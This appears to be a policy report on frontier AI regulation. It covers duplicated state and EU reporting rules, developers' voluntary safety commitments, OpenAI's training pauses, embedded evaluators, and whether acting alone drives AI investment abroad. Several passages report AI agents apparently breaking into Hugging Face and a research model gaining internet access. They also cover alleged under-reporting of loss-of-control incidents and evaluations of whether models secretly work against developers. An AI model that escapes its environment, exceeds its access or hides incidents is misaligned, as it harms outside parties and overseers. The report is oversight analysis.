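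California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges a public nuisance and unfair competition, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports, and does not rely on SB 53's reporting rule. A prosecutor can therefore act on an incident that was not reportable, but this suit came four months after the incident. Courts also decide such cases one at a time, so other developers learn little about what they should report.

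### What the duplication costs

Much of the paperwork overlaps. The developer's safety framework has to satisfy the AI Office, California and, from January, New York. California and New York require it to cover almost the same things, although New York also requires the developer to describe its practices "in detail". The quarterly summaries of internal risks go to both states as well. Illinois's own frontier AI law takes effect in January.

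Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of what these reporting requirements cost a developer. The industry's $600 billion figure for overriding state laws covers AI of every kind, so it doesn't isolate this cost. Commentators also disagree about how much a second state law adds to the burden. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argued in January that a second set of duties for the same risks creates more friction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded in February that California and New York had aligned their laws closely enough to spare developers a substantial extra burden.

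The statutes mostly support Carnegie on these two states. Both let developers include the transparency report in a larger document, such as the system card they already publish with a new model, so one well-written system card could satisfy both. The main additional requirements would be New York's registration and fees. Reporting incidents would be more of a burden, because the engineers trying to contain a failure would also have to work out which of several definitions it meets.

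### Models kept inside the company

A developer may run its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Narayan notes that during the July test, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. A report due at release comes too late to address anything that happens during this internal use.

The quarterly summaries are the main attempt to close the gap. They improve on the European and Hiroshima filings, but they cover only assessments the developer has made. A developer that never examined whether its agents could escape a test environment has nothing to summarise on that risk. Three months is also long compared with an incident like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked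 Hugging Face*.

California must restrict summaries of internal risks to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 lets the state pass some reports to the federal government and other agencies, but that provision mentions only incidents and whistleblowers, not internal risks. New York's office may send both incident reports and summaries of internal risks to other government bodies. A federal agency might therefore learn about a Californian company's internal model from New York, even though the company had also told California.

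SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public to the attorney general or a federal authority. Such a report could reveal a problem that a company had left out of its summaries, but only if an employee is willing to risk their career to make it.

OpenAI has since asked California to go further. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise confidential information. This requirement would have covered the July break-in, but the wording Engadget quotes does not mention reporting the findings to the state.

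### A common template

The simplest remedy is for regulators to agree on one form, with a shared core that the developer fills in once and a short annex for each regulator's special requirements. CSIS found that the American and European rules it compared all call for a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and publication of the framework in some form, so regulators already have most of what the shared core would need.

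*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests who should receive which information. Details of how a company trains its models would go only to governments, because competitors could exploit them. Information about risk assessments, incidents and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive information only if it contributed some. The paper also suggests reporting near misses. Two of its ten contributors worked at Google DeepMind, so the proposal came partly from within the industry.

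Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that copying existing rules keeps things simple but entrenches them, while writing new ones adds complexity but may improve on them. New York copied an existing incident definition, which saved companies from learning a second one but reproduced the gaps in the first. A template should therefore standardise how developers describe an event before regulators settle which events are serious enough to report. The repository planned under the Paris Call could hold the public parts of these reports.

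### Recognising another regulator's filing

A template makes each filing easier to write but leaves the number of filings the same. Under mutual recognition, one regulator accepts a filing made to another. California, New York and Illinois have each written a one-way version of this into law, in case Congress or a federal agency creates an equivalent rule. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains how it works:

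1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own requirement.
2. The developer declares that it will follow the federal standard.
3. Complying with the federal standard then counts as complying with the state requirement, and breaching it violates state law.

California and New York would accept equivalent federal rules only for incident reports. Illinois would also accept them for safety frameworks and audits. These provisions have had no practical effect so far, because Congress has not passed a frontier AI law.

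New York requires a developer to send the state a copy whenever it reports to federal authorities, while California may accept a federal rule under which the state receives no reports. New York's version is better, because sending a copy takes the developer almost no effort and the state still learns what happened.

None of these provisions covers foreign filings, so a report to the AI Office would not count in California. Extending them would be hard while the definitions differ so much. California could reasonably accept a European report of a death, since the European deadline is shorter. But it could not rely on European reports for deception that harmed nobody, because the developer might not have to report it in Europe. Regulators would probably have to recognise one another's filings one type of incident at a time.

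### A shared channel, and who decides what is minor

A shared channel would pass a warning from one recipient to the others. Narayan suggests that New York could share confidential AI safety reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators, without new legislation. This could be set up quickly because the Department of Financial Services already houses the office that will receive the reports. The platform would connect only American states at first, and it could carry only what developers had reported to one of them.

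The Frontier Model Forum already runs an information-sharing channel for developers. In March 2025 its members, which also include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to share information on weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum says the sharing led to concrete improvements in its first year, though it gives no examples that an outsider could check. It is still exploring how to include governments.

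The Forum wants the law to require reports only of clearly defined, serious incidents, and would leave near misses and minor events to voluntary channels like its own. A broad duty would give officials too many reports and make the important ones hard to find. Companies also share more freely when they do not fear penalties. If telling a competitor about a strange test result could trigger a legal duty to report it, lawyers would advise engineers to keep quiet. This is a serious argument, especially for a state office that is only now opening and may have few people who can interpret such reports.

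But under a voluntary system, developers would decide which incidents count as minor, and they have an interest in classifying more of them that way. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the allegation, and IBTimes UK notes that it does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. Some of the incidents not reported publicly may have been trivial, but the public cannot judge that without knowing what they were, and neither could the state until it began an investigation.

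The summer's incidents also raise doubts about whether the voluntary channel catches enough problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all signed the Forum's agreement more than a year earlier, yet Anthropic and Meta suffered the same configuration error at the same contractor. They may have exchanged warnings privately, but a mistake in a contractor's test setup does not clearly fit any of the Forum's three categories.

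American aviation does not leave this choice entirely to companies. Pilots can voluntarily report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. Airlines must notify accident investigators of certain events, such as a fire during flight, even if nobody is hurt. Regulators could do the same for frontier AI, with a neutral body to receive voluntary reports and a short list of the most dangerous near misses that developers must report. Obvious first entries would be a model leaving its test environment and the theft of a model's weights. New York may not need a new law to start, because the RAISE Act lets its office consider additional reporting requirements.

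## Have developers kept their voluntary commitments?

Developers have kept only some of their voluntary commitments. The companies with the most capable models have the best record. Companies in general did best on promises to publish something and worse on promises about internal security and sharing information with governments, which outsiders can rarely check. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice paused training on some of its strongest models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies.

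### The White House pledges of 2023

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check of whether the companies had kept them. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had asked outsiders to attack its model and find weaknesses. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

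The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that runs the developers' information-sharing channel, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories scored well because the commitments suited the way they already worked, in which case the pledges changed their behavior less than the scores suggest.

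Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Some of those zeros are harsh, because several of the companies mostly don't develop models, and publishing too much about security can help attackers. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to pass two of the three tests, so a company can publish something useful without revealing much to attackers.

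Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. This may be the study's most important result for coordinated governance, because governments cannot warn one another about dangers that developers have not told them about.

Some high scores overstate how well companies kept their commitments. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them, but many got full marks because they made no audio or image models. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

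A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments, because only one of them, on public reporting, called for companies to publish evidence of what they had done. The 53% measures how much the public could confirm, so the true rate of compliance could be higher. Wang and colleagues also found little evidence on whether binding rules work better, because most of those rules are so new.

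### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because they had a deadline. The UK government announced that the 16 signatories would publish safety frameworks, if they had not already, before the Paris summit in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. In March 2025 the evaluator METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks, one of which was still a draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the same twelve companies in December, so 60% of the signatories had done what they promised and none of the others had caught up since March.

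METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, includes six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (China), Mistral (France), Inflection AI (United States) and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some of these companies may have published frameworks after the list was compiled. Mistral has since signed the Paris Call, which is more demanding than the commitment it had missed.

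METR's comparison also shows which companies wrote down when they would halt a model, as they had promised at Seoul:

| What the framework contains | Companies |
|---|---|
| Conditions for halting both development and release | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Conditions for halting development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
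| Neither | Cohere |

Eleven of the 20 signatories had published some condition under which they would stop. METR recorded only whether a framework contained such a condition, so a weak one counts as much as a strict one. Nine of the 12 frameworks set capability thresholds. Only seven of the companies said they would try to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. Without that effort, a model could pass a threshold unnoticed.

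The best company frameworks still cover some dangers more fully than the law does. In 2026, one analyst scored 21 governance instruments, including laws, declarations and company frameworks, on how well they address 29 risks. A score of 0 meant the text did not address the risk, and 3 meant it contained both measures and a way to enforce them. The average score was 0.64, but on keeping AI aligned with human intentions and under control, Anthropic's framework scored 2.3 and the EU AI Act scored 1.3.

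One person coded the texts, and the low average partly reflects the method. A text written for one purpose gets zeros for everything else, so Anthropic's framework loses marks for its limited coverage of the economy. No voluntary text scored a 3 on any risk, almost by definition, because a 3 requires enforcement. The scores also measure only what the texts require, not whether anyone complies.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of overseeing AI and rated developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. Rost included them because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice. The ratings come from a single analyst.

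### How a company can fall short without breaking its word

Vague wording is the simplest reason it can be hard to tell whether a company kept a commitment. In 2023 the companies committed "generally" to a list of aims that included protecting children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for this because it worked with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. They credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct pointed the other way, because the White House had never explained what would count as meeting the commitment. Another assessor could reasonably have marked Meta down, though Meta would have had reasonable grounds to object.

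A company can also change a commitment after making it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels with increasingly strict safeguards. The company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy by then set capability thresholds for level 4 but lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" Anthropic had originally promised, which would show that a model was approaching those thresholds.

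An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. That revision changed the rule seven months before Anthropic reached level 3, so the company complied with the policy in force at the time. But the main list of versions did not mention the change, so readers had to find it in a marked-up document linked from the same page.

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026. Revising a policy quickly keeps it up to date, but the company alone decides what to change. It is most likely to reconsider a rule when the rule is about to delay a product.

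A framework may also let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

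The reasoning is sound for one company, since its caution prevents less harm once a similar danger already exists. But if every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one would influence the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions would slow the resulting decline in standards but might not stop it.

Finally, there may be nobody to check whether developers keep their commitments. The White House set up no system to monitor the 2023 pledges or report progress to the public. Wang and colleagues gave eleven companies zero for protecting their model weights, but could not tell which had poor security and which had published nothing about it. An official with the right to ask the companies could have found out in a few weeks.

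### OpenAI's training pauses

The best evidence that a framework can change a company's behavior comes from August 2026. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a model with "Critical" capabilities, even if the company has no plans to release it. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

Eleven days later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was slowing down because of Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from the results. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

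Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes what OpenAI did with the time:

- It isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and from one another.
- It extended automatic monitoring to more of what its models do with tools. Staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.
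- It accepted higher costs. The monitoring alone needs about 20% more computing power for the activity it covers, and the new security rules delayed research.

A developer that only wanted to look responsible could have taken an easier step. The framework's contribution is harder to judge, because OpenAI might have paused after the break-in anyway.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

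In each case, OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue. The pauses were also short, and a company that can stop for two weeks might not stop for six months while a competitor catches up.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff. They can also verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments, a check the 2023 pledges lacked.

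Control over publication determines whether the public learns what outside evaluators find. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* give the terms for two of the assessors.

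| Evaluator | What it examines | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices, with six staff on site | METR. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic, which must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, over four months | Apollo, with redactions. It can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
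| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Transluce, with redactions. It may not publish results about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR, under OpenAI's general terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire, under the general terms, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

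METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. Its staff have company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

OpenAI's arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects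 to deepen the relationships. OpenAI plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027, so Altman may still keep his promise.

The limit on internal-only models is more serious, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly running such a model. If Transluce found something similar, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full report, but the public would not see the result.

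None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. They should tell the public more about OpenAI's models and tests, but anyone checking whether the company kept a particular pledge will still have to rely mostly on the company's own account. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI nonetheless counts the assessments towards its promises under the White House accord.

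Evaluators also need time. After the July break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. Four months should allow Apollo to read far more of the evidence itself.

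OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators, and some depend on them for money. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but Anthropic is paying Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but a small nonprofit might not be.

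OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it needs a fixed limit. Otherwise, a company could postpone an embarrassing report by delaying the repair.

Under the definition of accountability in Rost's paper, somebody must be able to see what a company does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences. Embedded evaluators can see what a company does, and METR's right to dispute redactions publicly goes a small way towards making the company justify itself, but none of these evaluators can impose a penalty.

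### What evaluators ask for

METR published its own requests the day before Anthropic's announcement. It wanted private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Other groups were campaigning at about the same time. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compares four open letters from July to October. One was the AI employees' petition for international action, and the other three came from outside the companies:

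- **"Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators"** (September) came from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations, and has more than 200 signatures. It asks for the conditions of a credible evaluation to become standardised, written down and enforced.
- **"Trust Needs Evidence"** (October) came from researchers at Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations, and 141 people signed it. They want shared standards so that results are comparable between countries.
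- **"Centering Human Rights in AI Governance"** (October) has 84 signatories, mostly from outside the rich countries. They ask for oversight that includes more of the people AI affects and protects their rights.

All four letters call for independent oversight, and three also call for shared standards. Yet their organisers worked separately, and few people signed more than one. Pielemeier calls this a "critical lack of stakeholder coordination". He directs the Global Network Initiative, which helps lead the project behind the human rights letter, so he has an interest in bringing the others closer to it. The small overlap in signatures is still good evidence that he is right.

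This lack of coordination weakens the evaluators when they negotiate. OpenAI agreed different terms with Apollo and Transluce, and a developer that dislikes one evaluator's terms can turn to another. If all the evaluators insisted on the same minimum terms, a developer that needed an outside report would have to accept them.

The AI Evaluator Forum already publishes a standard on minimum operating conditions, called AEF-1. Transluce will use it to describe the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. Transluce will also list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If METR and Apollo did the same, a regulator in Brussels or Tokyo could judge how far to trust each report.

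## Does acting alone drive investment away?

A law could require the access that OpenAI and Anthropic now give evaluators on their own terms. But a government acting alone may fear that such a law would lead developers and their investors to prefer a country that requires less. Whether it should pass the law anyway depends on how much investment would leave and how much the law would improve safety.

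### A model with two countries

A small model makes the comparison easier. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. Countries A and B each have AI investment worth 10, and each chooses strict or lax oversight. Strict oversight has three effects:

- It costs the country that adopts it an amount *c*, in inspectors, paperwork and delayed products.
- It cuts the expected harm from AI by *h* in both countries, because accidents can cross borders.
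- It sends investment worth *m* to the other country, if that country is lax.

Let c = 1, h = 2 and m = 3. For example, h would be 2 if an accident would cost each country 20 and oversight lowered its probability from 20% to 10%. If both countries are strict, each pays for its own oversight and benefits from both countries' oversight, so it gets 10 − 1 + 2 + 2 = 13. If only A is strict, A gets 10 − 1 + 2 − 3 = 8, while B gets 10 + 2 + 3 = 15.

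| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A 13, B 13 | A 8, B 15 |
| A is lax | A 15, B 8 | A 10, B 10 |

A gets more by staying lax whatever B does. It gets 15 instead of 13 if B is strict, and 10 instead of 8 if B is lax. B faces the same choice, so both stay lax and get 10, although each would get 13 if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The dilemma disappears if m is small enough. A country gains from being strict alone whenever h is greater than c + m, which here means m is below 1. At m = 0.5, a country that is strict alone gets 10.5, compared with 10 if both are lax. If its neighbour is strict, it gets 13 by being strict too and 12.5 by staying lax. Both countries would then choose strict oversight without a treaty.

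However, governments act on the m they expect, which may be wrong. If both countries believe m is 3 when it is really 0.5, they will stay lax, and each will miss a gain it could have had by acting alone.

Some safety measures only work if everyone adopts them. A ban on publishing the files of dangerous models achieves little if developers next door publish similar ones. Suppose, then, that strict oversight improves safety only when both countries adopt it, and that it is then worth 5 to each. With c and m as before, the payoffs become:

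| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A 14, B 14 | A 6, B 13 |
| A is lax | A 13, B 6 | A 10, B 10 |

Now A should be strict if it expects B to be strict (14 against 13) and lax if it expects B to be lax (10 against 6). Once both countries are strict, or both are lax, neither gains by switching alone, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to be strict. A should choose strict oversight only if it puts the chance of B doing the same above 80%. If m falls to 0.5, a chance above 30% is enough, because A loses less if B turns out to be lax. Making access to a large market conditional on safety rules would lower m in both versions, since a developer that moved abroad would still have to comply to sell there.

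### Investment after the EU's data protection law

No one seems to have measured m for a frontier AI law, because the laws are too new. The closest evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and restricts how companies collect and use personal data. Fines can reach 4% of a company's global revenue.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding for technology ventures in the EU and the United States between July 2017 and September 2018. It subtracted the change in the United States from the change in the EU after GDPR took effect, so that a worldwide boom or slump would cancel out. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. Companies less than three years old were especially affected.

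Those figures cover only about four months under the law. For the published version, the researchers used data from January 2014 to April 2019. They estimated that monthly deals fell by 26.1%, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*.

The same three economists and a fourth, Mario Leccese, later studied which investors had reduced their investment. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises an early version of that work, which used 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019. European deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13%, or about $1.6 billion a year. The researchers found no statistically significant fall among European investors. The decline among American investors became smaller over time, and more of them joined deals led by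 a European investor.

The latest version, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), adds a comparison between industries that depend heavily on personal data and those that do not. This helps rule out, as an explanation, problems that affected all European companies alike. In the data-dependent industries, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms. The finding that American investors became more cautious therefore holds under a stricter test, but it applies to only one group of investors and one kind of company.

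The studies imply very different values of m. Jia and colleagues estimated that each country lost $3.38 million a week in each of two groups of industries. Across their 24 EU countries, that would come to about $8.4 billion a year. European venture investment was worth €42 billion in 2019, according to PitchBook's *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (2026), so the loss would be roughly a fifth of the total, while the second estimate, $1.6 billion, would be less than 4%. On the model's scale, where each country has investment worth 10, m would be about 2 under the first estimate and below 0.4 under the second. A government with the model's c and h should stay lax if it believes the first estimate and regulate alone if it believes the second.

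These conversions are rough, and the first is probably an overestimate, because money that moves from Europe to the United States lowers the European total and raises the American one, widening the gap by twice the amount that moved. The comparison also doesn't show where the money went. An investor who drops a European start-up might fund an American one, which counts toward m in the model, or might not fund any start-up, which counts toward c. An international agreement could recover m, but c would remain even if every country had the same law.

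Total venture investment in Europe rose after the GDPR took effect, from €32.8 billion in 2018 to €42 billion in 2019 and €51.9 billion in 2020, according to PitchBook. The law most likely slowed growth in some industries without causing an overall decline. *Economic impact of the GDPR*, a later review of the evidence by Decarolis and Firullo, reaches a similar conclusion, reporting a measurable slowdown in venture investment in data-driven industries and uneven compliance costs.

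A study of another European law found even less effect. *An Analysis of the Performance of European Venture Capital-Funded Startups* (Woodward and Blosser, 2026) examined the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest online platforms. Those platforms' purchases of European start-ups fell to zero in 2023 and 2024, but the total number of purchases by all buyers hardly changed. Venture investment fell after 2021 on both sides of the Atlantic. The study was done for CCIA, the technology trade group that wants Congress to override state AI laws, so its failure to find a collapse in European funding is more persuasive than it would be from a defender of the law.

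Frontier AI rules burden different companies than the GDPR does. The GDPR covers almost any company that handles personal data, including a start-up with three employees, and the youngest companies suffered most. The strictest duties in the Californian and New York laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which can pay for compliance teams. But a few investments in frontier AI are enormous. The five largest AI venture deals of 2025 made up about a quarter of the world total, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. If a law did deter one of those investors, the loss would be far larger than any in the GDPR studies.

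### Where the AI money went in 2025 and 2026

According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, Vice President JD Vance told the EU in February 2025 that its digital rules had made it "late to the race" in AI. Regional investment totals for 2025 appear to support him. The table combines private investment figures from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* with venture capital figures from the OECD.

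| | Private AI investment, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | Change from 2024 | AI venture capital received, 2025 (OECD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | +160.2% | $194 billion |
| Europe | $20.9 billion | +7.2% | – |
| EU | – | – | $15.8 billion |
| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | – | $13.8 billion |
| China | $12.4 billion | +32.2% | $13.9 billion |

The investment gap between the United States and Europe is much older than Europe's AI rules, though. Woodward and Blosser found that European start-ups across all industries raised 27% as much venture capital as American ones between 2015 and 2024. The AI Act only became law in 2024, so something else must explain most of the difference.

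Growth in European AI investment in 2025 is also uncertain. Dealroom's *European AI report 2026* (2026) puts European AI venture funding at $21.8 billion, close to Stanford HAI's total, but reports growth of 58% rather than 7%. The gap arises mainly because the two sources have different figures for 2024. Someone could cite the 7% to argue that the AI Act stopped investment, or the 58% to argue that it did no harm.

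Britain is a better example for Vance. It has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and by the OECD's figures it attracted nearly as much AI venture capital as all 27 EU members together. But three deals made up about half of the British total, and Stanford HAI's figure for Britain is less than half the OECD's. Britain also had a head start, and has received slightly more private AI investment since 2013 than Germany and France combined.

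Technology companies in Europe raised €27.8 billion between July and September 2026, 32.4% more than a year earlier, according to Tech.eu's *Europe's tech funding rebounds to €27.8B, fuelled by billion-euro mega-rounds* (2026). Mistral raised €3 billion of this and the data-centre company Nscale about €6.3 billion, so two companies accounted for a third of the total. A few deals this large can make any region's policy look like a success or a failure.

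American investors have not avoided Europe's AI companies since the AI Act passed either. Deals with American investors made up about 71% of the value of European AI venture funding in the first nine months of 2025, up from 57.5% in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *EU Tech Firms Look to US for AI Funding*. This is the opposite of what happened after the GDPR. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that European rules generally drive investors away, though investors might have put in still more without the AI Act.

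### Capital, energy and talent

Most of the transatlantic gap probably has causes that an AI law would not affect. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford makes this argument about digital regulation in general. She attributes American companies' success to deeper features of the country's legal and technological system, which the EU has not managed to copy.

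Annual venture investment has averaged 0.7% of GDP in the United States and 0.2% in the EU, according to NBER. The founder of one AI security company told the Wall Street Journal that he could not have raised what he needed from European investors, and that American investors understood how much money a start-up needed to spend. Dealroom points out that European pension funds hold €13 trillion and could put more of it into start-ups. It also blames regulatory "friction". Dealroom wrote its report with Prosus, a technology investor that would benefit from both more capital and fewer rules.

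Energy matters because so much AI spending goes on data centres. The OECD found that companies in computing infrastructure and hosting received $109.3 billion of the $258.7 billion in AI venture capital in 2025. OpenAI's contract with Oracle that year was for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. A country whose grid cannot supply sites of that size will lose them however lenient its AI law is. The frontier rules in Europe and the American states also fall mainly on the company that develops a model, not on the owner of the data centre where it runs. This should reassure governments such as Kenya's or India's, which mostly want data centres, as long as they regulate models and not the data centres themselves.

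Talent is harder to measure, but differences between US states suggest that it matters a lot. The states share a currency, federal law and a capital market. Yet California received $218 billion of private AI investment in 2025, more than three-quarters of the national total, while more than half of the states received less than $100 million each. The most likely reason is that the engineers, founders and investors are already in California. Another state could not easily draw them away, even if it had no AI rules.

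### How developers responded to the laws

California also offers the most direct test of whether a frontier AI law drives developers away. Its law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco, and in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of $1.3 trillion to $1.45 trillion, according to an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. The 2025 investment figures are weak evidence of SB 53's effect, since the governor only signed it that September, but nothing in developers' conduct during 2026 suggests that they plan to leave.

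Chatham House, a British think tank, reports that most of the major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's Code of Practice. They had little to gain from moving, because the AI Act applies to models that a company offers in the EU, wherever it trained them. A developer could avoid the Act only by giving up its European customers. This makes m smaller than it would be for a tax on research laboratories, which a company could avoid by building its laboratory elsewhere.

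This evidence covers only mild rules. A CSIS comparison found that the American laws that passed mostly require things the large developers already did. A developer that stays in California when it has to publish a safety framework might still leave if the state could cap its research or shut down its models, as the governor's advisers proposed in November. Mild rules have a low m but may also have a low h, so a country may gain least from regulating alone in the cases where it can do so safely.

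### How the fear shaped policy

Fear of losing investment has influenced governments more than the evidence seems to justify. Chatham House writes that "the gravitational pull of investment is stronger than that of comprehensive policy". Before the AI Act passed, France and Germany lobbied to weaken its requirements for general-purpose models, citing competitiveness. The British government came to power promising to regulate AI but has since concentrated on attracting American investment.

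The sums involved help explain why governments worry about driving investment away. Chatham House cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will reach $527 billion in 2026. One per cent of that, more than $5 billion, would be a major investment in most countries. A minister who attracts a data centre can open it before the next election, but she will get no credit for preventing an accident.

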